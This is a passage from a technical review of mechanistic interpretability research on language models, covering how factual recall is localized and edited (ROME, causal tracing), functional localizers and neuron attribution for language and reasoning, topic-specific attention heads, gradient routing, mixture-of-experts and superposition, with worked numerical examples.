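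Meng and colleagues then restored the stream at a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the low layers no longer had its effect, but it still did when they held the attention outputs instead. This is good evidence that, in this model, the middle MLP blocks do something necessary with the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLP blocks recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well, so their account doesn't tie a particular fact to a particular block.

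To test it, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one block's weights to insert a new fact. ROME treats the block's second matrix, *W*, as a memory whose key is the pattern of activity over all the block's neurons when it processes the subject. This differs from the reading above, where each neuron has its own key. To make the pattern $k_*$ produce a new output $v_*$, ROME sets

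$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The matrix *C* summarizes the neurons' activity on Wikipedia text and limits the change to other stored patterns. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the old output and leaves exactly $v_*$.

Suppose *W* = (2, 0), $k_*$ = (1, 1) and *C* is the identity matrix. The old output is 2. To change it to 4, ROME computes Λ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and $\hat{W}$ = (3, 1). The key (1, −1), which is perpendicular to $k_*$, still produces 2. But the key (1, 0) overlaps with $k_*$, and its output changes from 2 to 3. An edit can therefore affect any other subject whose activity pattern resembles that of the edited one.

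Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table covers 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL. It gives the percentage of cases where the edited model preferred the new answer, first on the edited statement and then on paraphrases. The next column gives how often similar subjects kept their correct answer, and the last combines all three scores.

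| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than doing nothing, although Dai and colleagues had developed the method for BERT, a different kind of model. ROME's edits also affected more than the edited sentence. After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as expected from the tracing results.

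However, edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". This fits a learned link from a cue to a response better than a single record that connects the two. ROME also finds $v_*$ by searching for a block output that makes the model give the new answer, so a successful edit shows that later layers respond to such an output but is weaker evidence of what the block stored before the edit.

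### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Meng and colleagues compared the two on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They measured the success of an edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer toward 1:

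$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing placed many facts in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 that the editing methods use. Yet ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

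This result may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing results and editing success was strongest when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite the same noise that tracing uses.

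Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer may then override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and a large enough addition can outweigh the rest. They concede that it is also puzzling, because a transformer's layers are not interchangeable and later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

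They conclude that tracing identifies which internal states carry information about the answer, while editing finds places where changing the weights can alter it. Tracing has still helped show that the last subject token is important. But ROME's success doesn't confirm that the block it edited stored the original fact, and the same objection applies to rewriting knowledge neurons.

### Three steps of recall

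*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as each model completes about 1,200 factual prompts. It proposes that recall has three steps, with the first done mainly by MLP blocks and the last mainly by attention heads.

In the first step, early layers enrich the subject by adding many of its properties to the stream at its last token, before the model selects the relevant one. Geva and colleagues converted the stream at that position to a ranking of tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that position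 reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing ten attention steps reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten blocks at once is a crude intervention, but the contrast with attention is large.

In the second step, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position. In experiments, blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers. So the last position usually receives the relation before it receives information from the subject.

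In the third step, attention uses the relation to extract the right property. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention step at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream vector, so attention selected it from many properties rather than copying the top-ranked one. Replacing the subject's stream vectors with versions from before the MLP blocks had enriched them reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

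Attention heads also seem to store some of the associations. Geva and colleagues multiplied the subject's token embeddings by each head's value and output matrices and checked whether the answer was among the top ten tokens. At least one head linked the subject to the answer this way in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Some heads contained hundreds of such links. The test is approximate because a head normally receives an enriched vector rather than a bare embedding, but the result contradicts the view that only MLP blocks store facts.

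Different heads extract different things. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studies prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Subject heads attend to the person and extract his properties, including irrelevant ones, so they might promote "basketball" and "Chicago". Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many possible answers, such as "basketball", "tennis" and "football". Mixed heads do both. On this account, no single component looks up the answer. The model adds the heads' outputs, and "basketball" scores highest because both subject and relation heads promote it.

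The division of labour also depends on the prompt and the model. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that in GPT-2 small, heads 9.8 and 10.0 move a country's name to the last position when the model has to give its capital. Head 10.0 is also one of the name movers Wang and colleagues found in the task with Mary and John. If these heads mainly move the country's name, at least part of the lookup may happen after the move.

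*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger difference between model families. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more to recall at the last subject token than MLP blocks did. It also argues that an earlier way of measuring the MLP contribution didn't suppress the influence of attention enough. The central role of MLP blocks at that position may therefore be partly specific to GPT models, which the best-known experiments used.

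### How facts share weights

Storing each fact in its own neuron would also be wasteful. If the stream has 1,024 dimensions, a neuron's key and value have 1,024 numbers each, so each fact would take up 2,048 parameters. Choosing one answer out of 4,096 takes only 12 bits. Garcia and colleagues show that any memory with a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least on the order of *F* log |*V*| parameters to be able to store any possible set of *F* facts with |*V*| possible answers.

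Garcia and colleagues then construct MLPs that come close to this minimum by spreading every fact over all the neurons. For each fact, the construction multiplies the answer's vector by the pattern of activity that the fact's key produces, and adds the result to the output matrix. This is called a Hebbian memory, after a theory of learning in the brain. Facts stored this way interfere with one another when their keys overlap, but the MLP's non-linearity reduces the interference. For example, if two keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, querying a linear memory with the first key also returns 0.3 of the second fact's answer. Their MLP approximates the square of the dot product, so it returns only about 0.09 of that answer.

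The memory works as long as the right answer's score is higher than that of any other answer, a gap that they call the margin. When the keys and answers point in random directions, the margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

where *m* is the number of neurons, *d* the width of the stream and *C* a constant. The number of facts that the block can hold therefore grows roughly with *m* × *d*, far faster than the number of neurons. Inside a transformer, attention gives the block a noisy version of the key, so the margin must be well above zero. In a task where the key was hidden among junk tokens, the best earlier construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters for the same number of facts.

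The construction proves that a block can store facts efficiently without giving any fact its own neuron, but not that trained models store facts this way. If BERT spread each fact evenly over thousands of neurons, zeroing four of them would have had almost no effect, but Dai and colleagues found a drop of 29%. Trained models probably fall somewhere between one neuron per fact and an even spread. Partly for this reason, some researchers now use tools such as sparse autoencoders to extract features that combine many neurons.

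Sharing also explains why changing one fact can damage others. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings. A typical fact gives the entity two places clockwise from another. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts. Using ROME to correct a fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered its accuracy on the other facts by an average of about 22 percentage points, and by just as much on facts that the editing procedure was supposed to preserve.

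Inserting false facts caused even more damage if they conflicted strongly with the ring. Accuracy on the protected facts fell by about 2 points when the false answer was one place away from the true one, and by about 67 points when it was two places away. The unedited model's internal representations of the entities also formed a ring, and edits that distorted this ring more reduced accuracy more. Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they inserted false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's ring of months broke up, and its score on a general reasoning test gradually declined as the false answers moved further from the true ones.

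This toy model is small and its facts depend on one another, so it probably exaggerates the harm from changing an isolated fact. In the CounterFact test, ROME lowered the score on similar subjects only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Repeated editing is harder. When Garcia and colleagues edited 10% of the facts in a small transformer, earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30%, while replacing the whole MLP block with one built to store the new set of facts worked almost perfectly.

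### Does a fact have a place?

There is good evidence that MLP blocks matter for factual recall in GPT models, because tracing and knockouts measure different things and both point to the blocks that process the subject. The Qwen results are a reason not to extend this conclusion to all transformers. A block can reasonably be described as a memory if that means a large set of overlapping associations between input patterns and outputs. But MLP blocks also do things that stored facts would not explain well, such as most of the comparison between numbers in the task of predicting a later year.

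No single fact is known to have its own location in a transformer. The neurons linked to one fact overlap with those linked to others, edits at many layers can override it, and attention heads may store part of the association. If factual recall has a specialist module of the kind that workspace theories describe, it is more likely to be a group of early MLP blocks and later attention heads than a single neuron or block. In the evidence so far, that group handles facts about athletes, companies and cities, so it would specialize in factual recall in general rather than in one subject.

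## Can a whole capability be localized in a few components?

Understanding language, doing arithmetic or working out what someone else believes involves many narrower tasks, such as copying a name or recalling a fact. Workspace theories usually describe specialist modules at the level of these broader capabilities. Researchers have looked for the capabilities in language models with the functional localizer, a method from neuroscience. It reliably finds units that language depends on, but it mostly fails for reasoning. Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer gives clearer evidence that reasoning abilities are partly separate.

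### The functional localizer

Neuroscientists identify the brain's language network by its function. They have people read sentences and strings of non-words, and mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
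2. They recorded every unit after each layer. A unit here is one number in the residual stream at one layer, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, has 131,072 units.
3. They ranked the units by how reliably their activation was larger for sentences than for non-words.
4. They ablated up to 1% of the units from the top of the ranking and compared the damage with that from ablating as many random units.

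The ranking uses Welch's *t* statistic:

$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $m_S$ and $m_N$ are a unit's mean activation magnitudes for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. Suppose unit A averages 1.2 for sentences and 1.0 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. Unit B averages 3.0 and 2.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Unit A gets *t* = 11 and unit B gets *t* = 5.5, so the localizer prefers a small, consistent difference to a larger, noisy one.

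These units are dimensions of the residual stream, not attention heads or MLP neurons. All earlier layers write to the stream, so ablating one unit removes part of the output of many heads and MLP blocks. The localizer can show that a capability depends on a small part of the stream, but not which components implement the capability.

### Units for language

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Mistral 7B normally completes "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It repeated the word "fool" without its top 1% of language units, but still completed the sentence correctly without a random 1%. The table gives the average score on three language benchmarks for five of the models.

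| Model | Intact | 0.125% language units removed | 1% language units removed | 1% random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |

One of the benchmarks, BLiMP, tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%. Removing Llama 2 13B's language units lowered its score from 84.8% to 51.4%. All ten models did much worse without their language units than without randomly chosen units, which is strong evidence that their language ability depends on the language units.

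The evidence that these units do little besides language is weaker. They responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as the human language network does. But people with damage to that network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people, whereas a model without its language units can no longer understand its input. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that such a model fails any task given in words. The ablation therefore can't separate language from the model's other abilities.

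A follow-up study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), looked for finer divisions within language. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, it located the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Repeating this on two halves of a phenomenon's sentences gave sets of units that overlapped by 63% to 95%. Randomly relabelled sentences gave an overlap of about 1%, so the consistency doesn't come from a few units that are always unusually active.

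Ablating these units lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy didn't fall more on phenomena with more consistent units. A unit can therefore respond to a grammatical error every time without the model's judgement depending on it.

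Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that phenomena in the same grammatical category shared units mainly when they involved agreement, the matching of forms such as "the keys are". Determiner-noun agreement phenomena shared 69% of their units, and subject-verb agreement phenomena shared 40%. Phenomena involving quantifiers shared very few units with one another, as did those involving irregular forms. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. These models seem to rely on several partly overlapping sets of units for grammar, including a fairly general one for agreement.

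### Units for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from neuroscience. To find the counterpart of the *multiple demand network*, brain areas that respond more as a task gets harder, they contrasted sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. To find units for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others think, they contrasted ten stories about people's false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs.

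They found evidence of reasoning units in three of ten models and theory-of-mind units in four. The table gives scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark with four possible answers per question, for the three models with apparent reasoning units and the two models that scored highest when intact.

| Model | Intact | Reasoning units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
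| Gemma 1.1 7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |

In the two best models, removing random units hurt performance as much as removing the reasoning units, so the results don't support the idea that some models lack reasoning units because they reason poorly. Even the positive results are doubtful, because a multiple demand network should matter more for harder questions. In Phi-3.5 Mini, the clearest case, removing the reasoning units lowered scores by 11.6 points more than removing random ones on the easiest questions, but by only 8.4 points more on the hardest.

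The theory-of-mind results are similar. Removing Mistral 7B's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 79% to 64%, while removing random units lowered it to 70%. But in Qwen2.5 3B, removing theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy only from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggested that larger models might show clearer specialization. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier work, reports a larger test. It covered 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and used three benchmarks for each ability. It added a second control, the units with the *lowest* activation during the localizer task.

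Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the least active units did the most damage. On the theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer hurt performance more than removing those from the theory-of-mind localizer. The method therefore still failed in larger models.

The models may still have specialized parts for reasoning. The arithmetic contrast confounds difficulty with the size of the numbers, so the units it selects may just respond to large numbers. The theory-of-mind contrast uses only ten stories, and units that respond to people rather than photographs would also pass it. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using broader sets of examples and testing components inside each layer as well as the layer's output.

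### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got much better results by looking at MLP neurons and choosing them in a different way. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on distinct networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored each neuron *i* by

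$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and *L* is the difference between the logits of the two answers. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two prompts *and* the answer is sensitive to it. If its activation is 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit difference, its score is 0.15. This method, attribution patching, approximates what activation patching would find without running a separate test for each neuron.

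Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Sorting the tasks into four groups by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

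They then removed one task's neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on a different task. The table gives the average drop in accuracy.

| Source of the removed neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
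| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models without the neurons for a language task made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason, a separation that the localizer studies could not show. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results. Four of the models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, come from releases that Jamaa and colleagues also tested, so the difference in results probably comes more from the method than from the models.

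If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard index of 12.9%, they share about 23% of their neurons, so most of the important neurons for a task are not important for a typical task in the same domain. An index of 3.0% corresponds to about 6%, far more than the fraction of a percent that randomly chosen sets would share, so the domains are not completely separate.

The tasks within a domain also share more than the reasoning they require. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last position before the answer, so some shared neurons may simply produce a type of answer, such as a number.

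Two results count against the objection that the domains differ only in vocabulary. First, GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Second, a difference between domains remained after controlling for the similarity of the prompts. Both results answer the objection about prompts well, but neurons that promote similar kinds of answer could still explain part of the overlap. The GPT-2 result doesn't rule this out, because a model that fails the reasoning tasks may also lack neurons that promote the right kind of answer.

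Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early ones, so whole MLP blocks don't specialize in one domain. If these models have a module for reasoning about the physical world, it is a small set of neurons spread over many blocks that also contain neurons for other domains.

### Neurons for one natural language

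Researchers have looked for neurons in multilingual language models that serve only one language. The usual standard is a *double dissociation*, meaning that removing the Chinese neurons should hurt Chinese more than English, and vice versa. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested for this in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked MLP neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, set the top ones to zero, and measured the loss on 44 new sentences in each language.

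Removing Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models. Only five showed a double dissociation, in which removing English neurons also hurt performance in English significantly more than in Chinese. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the supposed English neurons hurt performance in Chinese more than in English.

The result also depended on how the experimenters ranked the neurons. In nine models, they ranked neurons by how much more strongly each fired for one language than for the other. With this ranking, the Chinese effect and the previously weaker English effect were each significant in seven models. A neuron can fire strongly for a language without the model needing it. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that most models have some language-specific structure, but which language appears to have its own neurons depends on the measure.

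Much of a multilingual model's linguistic ability is probably shared across languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) zeroed parameters instead of activations, and found that zeroing those important to all the languages raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing those important to one language caused more selective damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise found that the units for subject-verb agreement partly overlap across 57 languages, and overlap more between languages with more similar grammar.

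### Heads for a topic

Attention heads can also specialize in a subject. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, describe each head by the tokens it promotes. They collect the head's outputs over many prompts as the rows of a matrix *H*, and use the unembedding matrix *D*, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, as a dictionary. The method then looks for an approximation

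$$H \approx W D$$

in which *W* uses only a few tokens. It picks the token whose direction best matches the outputs across all prompts, finds the best fit with the tokens chosen so far, subtracts that fit, and repeats the procedure on what remains. Reading one output vector as logits, as in the earlier work on MLP values, amounts to a single step of this on a single prompt.

In Mistral 7B, the method found a head in layer 25 whose top tokens were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and one in layer 24 with "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". Some labels are looser, such as "politics" for a head whose top tokens were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

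Basile and colleagues find the heads for a chosen topic by restricting the dictionary to words about it and ranking the heads by how much of the variation in their output these words explain. They selected heads for country names and reversed the sign of those heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country, while the score on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

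Reversing 32 heads associated with offensive words reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of its usual level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads resulted in 113% and 95%. In models that process both images and text, changing about 1% of the heads could suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in image classification and captions.

These results show that some heads mostly write words about one subject, so they resemble the domain-specific modules of workspace theories more than general-purpose mover heads do. But reversing a head is a harsher test than removing it. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "France", removing it lowers the logit by 2.0, while reversing it lowers the logit by 4.0 because the head now subtracts 2.0. The experiment shows that these heads can control whether the model names a country, but it overstates how much the model relies on them.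 A head that writes country names may also be a mover head that usually copies from places where a country is mentioned.

### Arithmetic as many small rules

Finding the neurons for a capability doesn't show that they carry out a single procedure. A 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many simple heuristics instead of one general algorithm. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as a result in a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit those patterns.

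Suppose the prompt is "86 + 15 =". One neuron responds to sums between 95 and 105 and adds 1 to the logit of every number in that range. Another responds to sums that end in 1 and adds 1 to the logits of 91, 101, 111 and so on. Only 101 gets a boost from both, so the model answers correctly although neither neuron adds the numbers. If either neuron were removed, 101 would tie with several wrong answers.

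Wu, Zhao and Chen found neurons that could support such rules. They gave models the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 40, and in every model found neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of some range. Ranking neurons by how steadily their activation rises or falls with *n* had missed all of these, because it favours neurons that respond most to the smallest or largest numbers. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, many of the range neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they don't just respond to digits. The test didn't involve any sums, so it doesn't show that the models use these neurons to add.

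If arithmetic works this way, it is localized to a particular set of neurons but spread across many of them. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in different formats use many of the same neurons, and that code and logic tasks share some of them. The shared neurons could be a large collection of rules useful for many problems. Removing them would then damage formal reasoning as a whole, even if no single neuron or small group of them can reason.

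### Specialization by training and by design

The neurons and heads discussed so far developed their functions during training. Han and colleagues suggest that they specialize because separation reduces interference. A model reading a detective novel has to follow the grammar, the motives and the physical evidence at once, and separate neurons keep these from being confused. Separate neurons also make it less likely that learning about one domain will overwrite what the model has learned about another. Brains may also save energy by activating fewer neurons, but nothing in a language model's training penalizes active neurons.

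Han and colleagues go further and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models. They compare this with echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and whales. But language models learn from text written by people, who divide their writing into subjects such as mathematics and social life. Brains and language models are therefore not fully independent cases, and the similarity in their specialization could come partly from the training data.

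Developers can also impose specialization. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts which parameters learn from which data. Ordinary training changes each parameter $\theta_i$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss on the current text *x*. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies that change by a mask:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

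where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the parameter may learn from this kind of text and 0 if not. For example, a developer could let texts about viruses change only 100 chosen neurons in each block. If the model then keeps most of its knowledge of viruses in those neurons, removing them should remove the knowledge with little damage elsewhere.

The mask determines which parts of the model learn from the labelled texts, not what the chosen neurons compute. Those neurons could also learn things useful for other subjects, and the rest of the model could learn about viruses from unlabelled texts. Ablation is still needed to check whether the parts of the model specialized as planned.

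Mixture-of-experts models have separate components by design, but usually without assigned subjects. They replace the single MLP block in a layer with several, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores:

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{top-}k(x)} p_e(x)\, \text{FF}_e(x)$$

where $p_e(x)$ is the router's weight for expert *e*. With eight experts and *k* = 2, each token uses a quarter of the layer's expert parameters. According to Han and colleagues, developers adopted this design largely for efficiency, and that purpose doesn't require experts to specialize by subject.

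Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer released in December 2023, showed little specialization by subject when its developers looked for it. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts went to the experts in very similar proportions. Some kinds of token, such as the indentation in computer code, consistently went to the same experts. This is evidence of specialization by token type in one early model, though similar overall proportions could hide differences in which tokens each expert receives.

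Experts can specialize by subject if developers train them to. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model whose experts have specialties modelled on brain networks. It reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. This shows that such specialization need not reduce performance, but not that ordinary experts develop it on their own. Routing records can't establish that either, because they show which expert processed a token but not what it contributed. Testing whether an expert specializes in biology would require removing it and comparing the drop in performance on biology with the drop on other subjects.

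## Does each component have only one job?

A neuron that matters for physical reasoning, or a head that writes country names, may also do unrelated work that nobody tested for. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. One head in GPT-2 small comes close to having a single job, but most of that model's heads seem to have several. Some researchers therefore look for specialization in units smaller than heads.

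### Three features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features of a text than they have dimensions by letting features share them, instead of giving each feature its own neuron or its own dimension of the residual stream. Nelson Elhage and other researchers studied this hypothesis in small models in 2022. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary model, under this hypothesis, as approximating a much larger network in which the features are separate.

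Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: A (the text is about sport), B (it is in French) and C (it is a list). The model can assign the features directions 120 degrees apart, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
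|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference, since those features are absent. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the interference when only one feature is present. When A and B occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three occur, the model loses all of them. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of these features have more than one. The model can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors.

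The example also shows why neurons should be polysemantic. All three features change the activation of one neuron, and features B and C also change the other's. Any choice of directions would make at least one neuron respond to several features, because there are three features and only two neurons. The same argument applies to heads. Each head in GPT-2 small passes its output through 64 numbers, so a head that moves more than 64 features can't keep them all separate. Superposition also predicts that a single job will often involve several components, just as B and C each change both neurons.

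However, a head can be polysemantic without superposition. It could use 32 of its 64 dimensions for one job and the other 32 for a second, without interference.

### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for a component with one main job, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for names. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war".

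McDougall and colleagues tested this account on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of completions where removing the head changed the output most. In 80% of these samples, the model had been predicting a word from earlier in the text, the head attended to that word, and it was among the ten words the head suppressed most.

The head's weights support the same account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head suppress it more than almost any other. For 95.7%, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token better than any other. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might just have been matching identical tokens. To check, McDougall and colleagues built the query from the token itself, and the match was much weaker.

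They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. From its output they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it attends to. From its attention they kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

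Here *D* is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. The share explained was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention raised it to 95.2%, and restricting only the output raised it to 81.1%, so most of what the account misses is in the head's output. In the 1% of completions where the head mattered most, the share explained was 88.1%.

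This is much stronger evidence than a test on a single task, because it covers the head's direct effect on all kinds of text. It supports the claim that the head has one main job, but not that it has only one, since the remaining 23% could be other functions or finer details of the same one. The attention filter is also loose, keeping ten tokens in a text of 200, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

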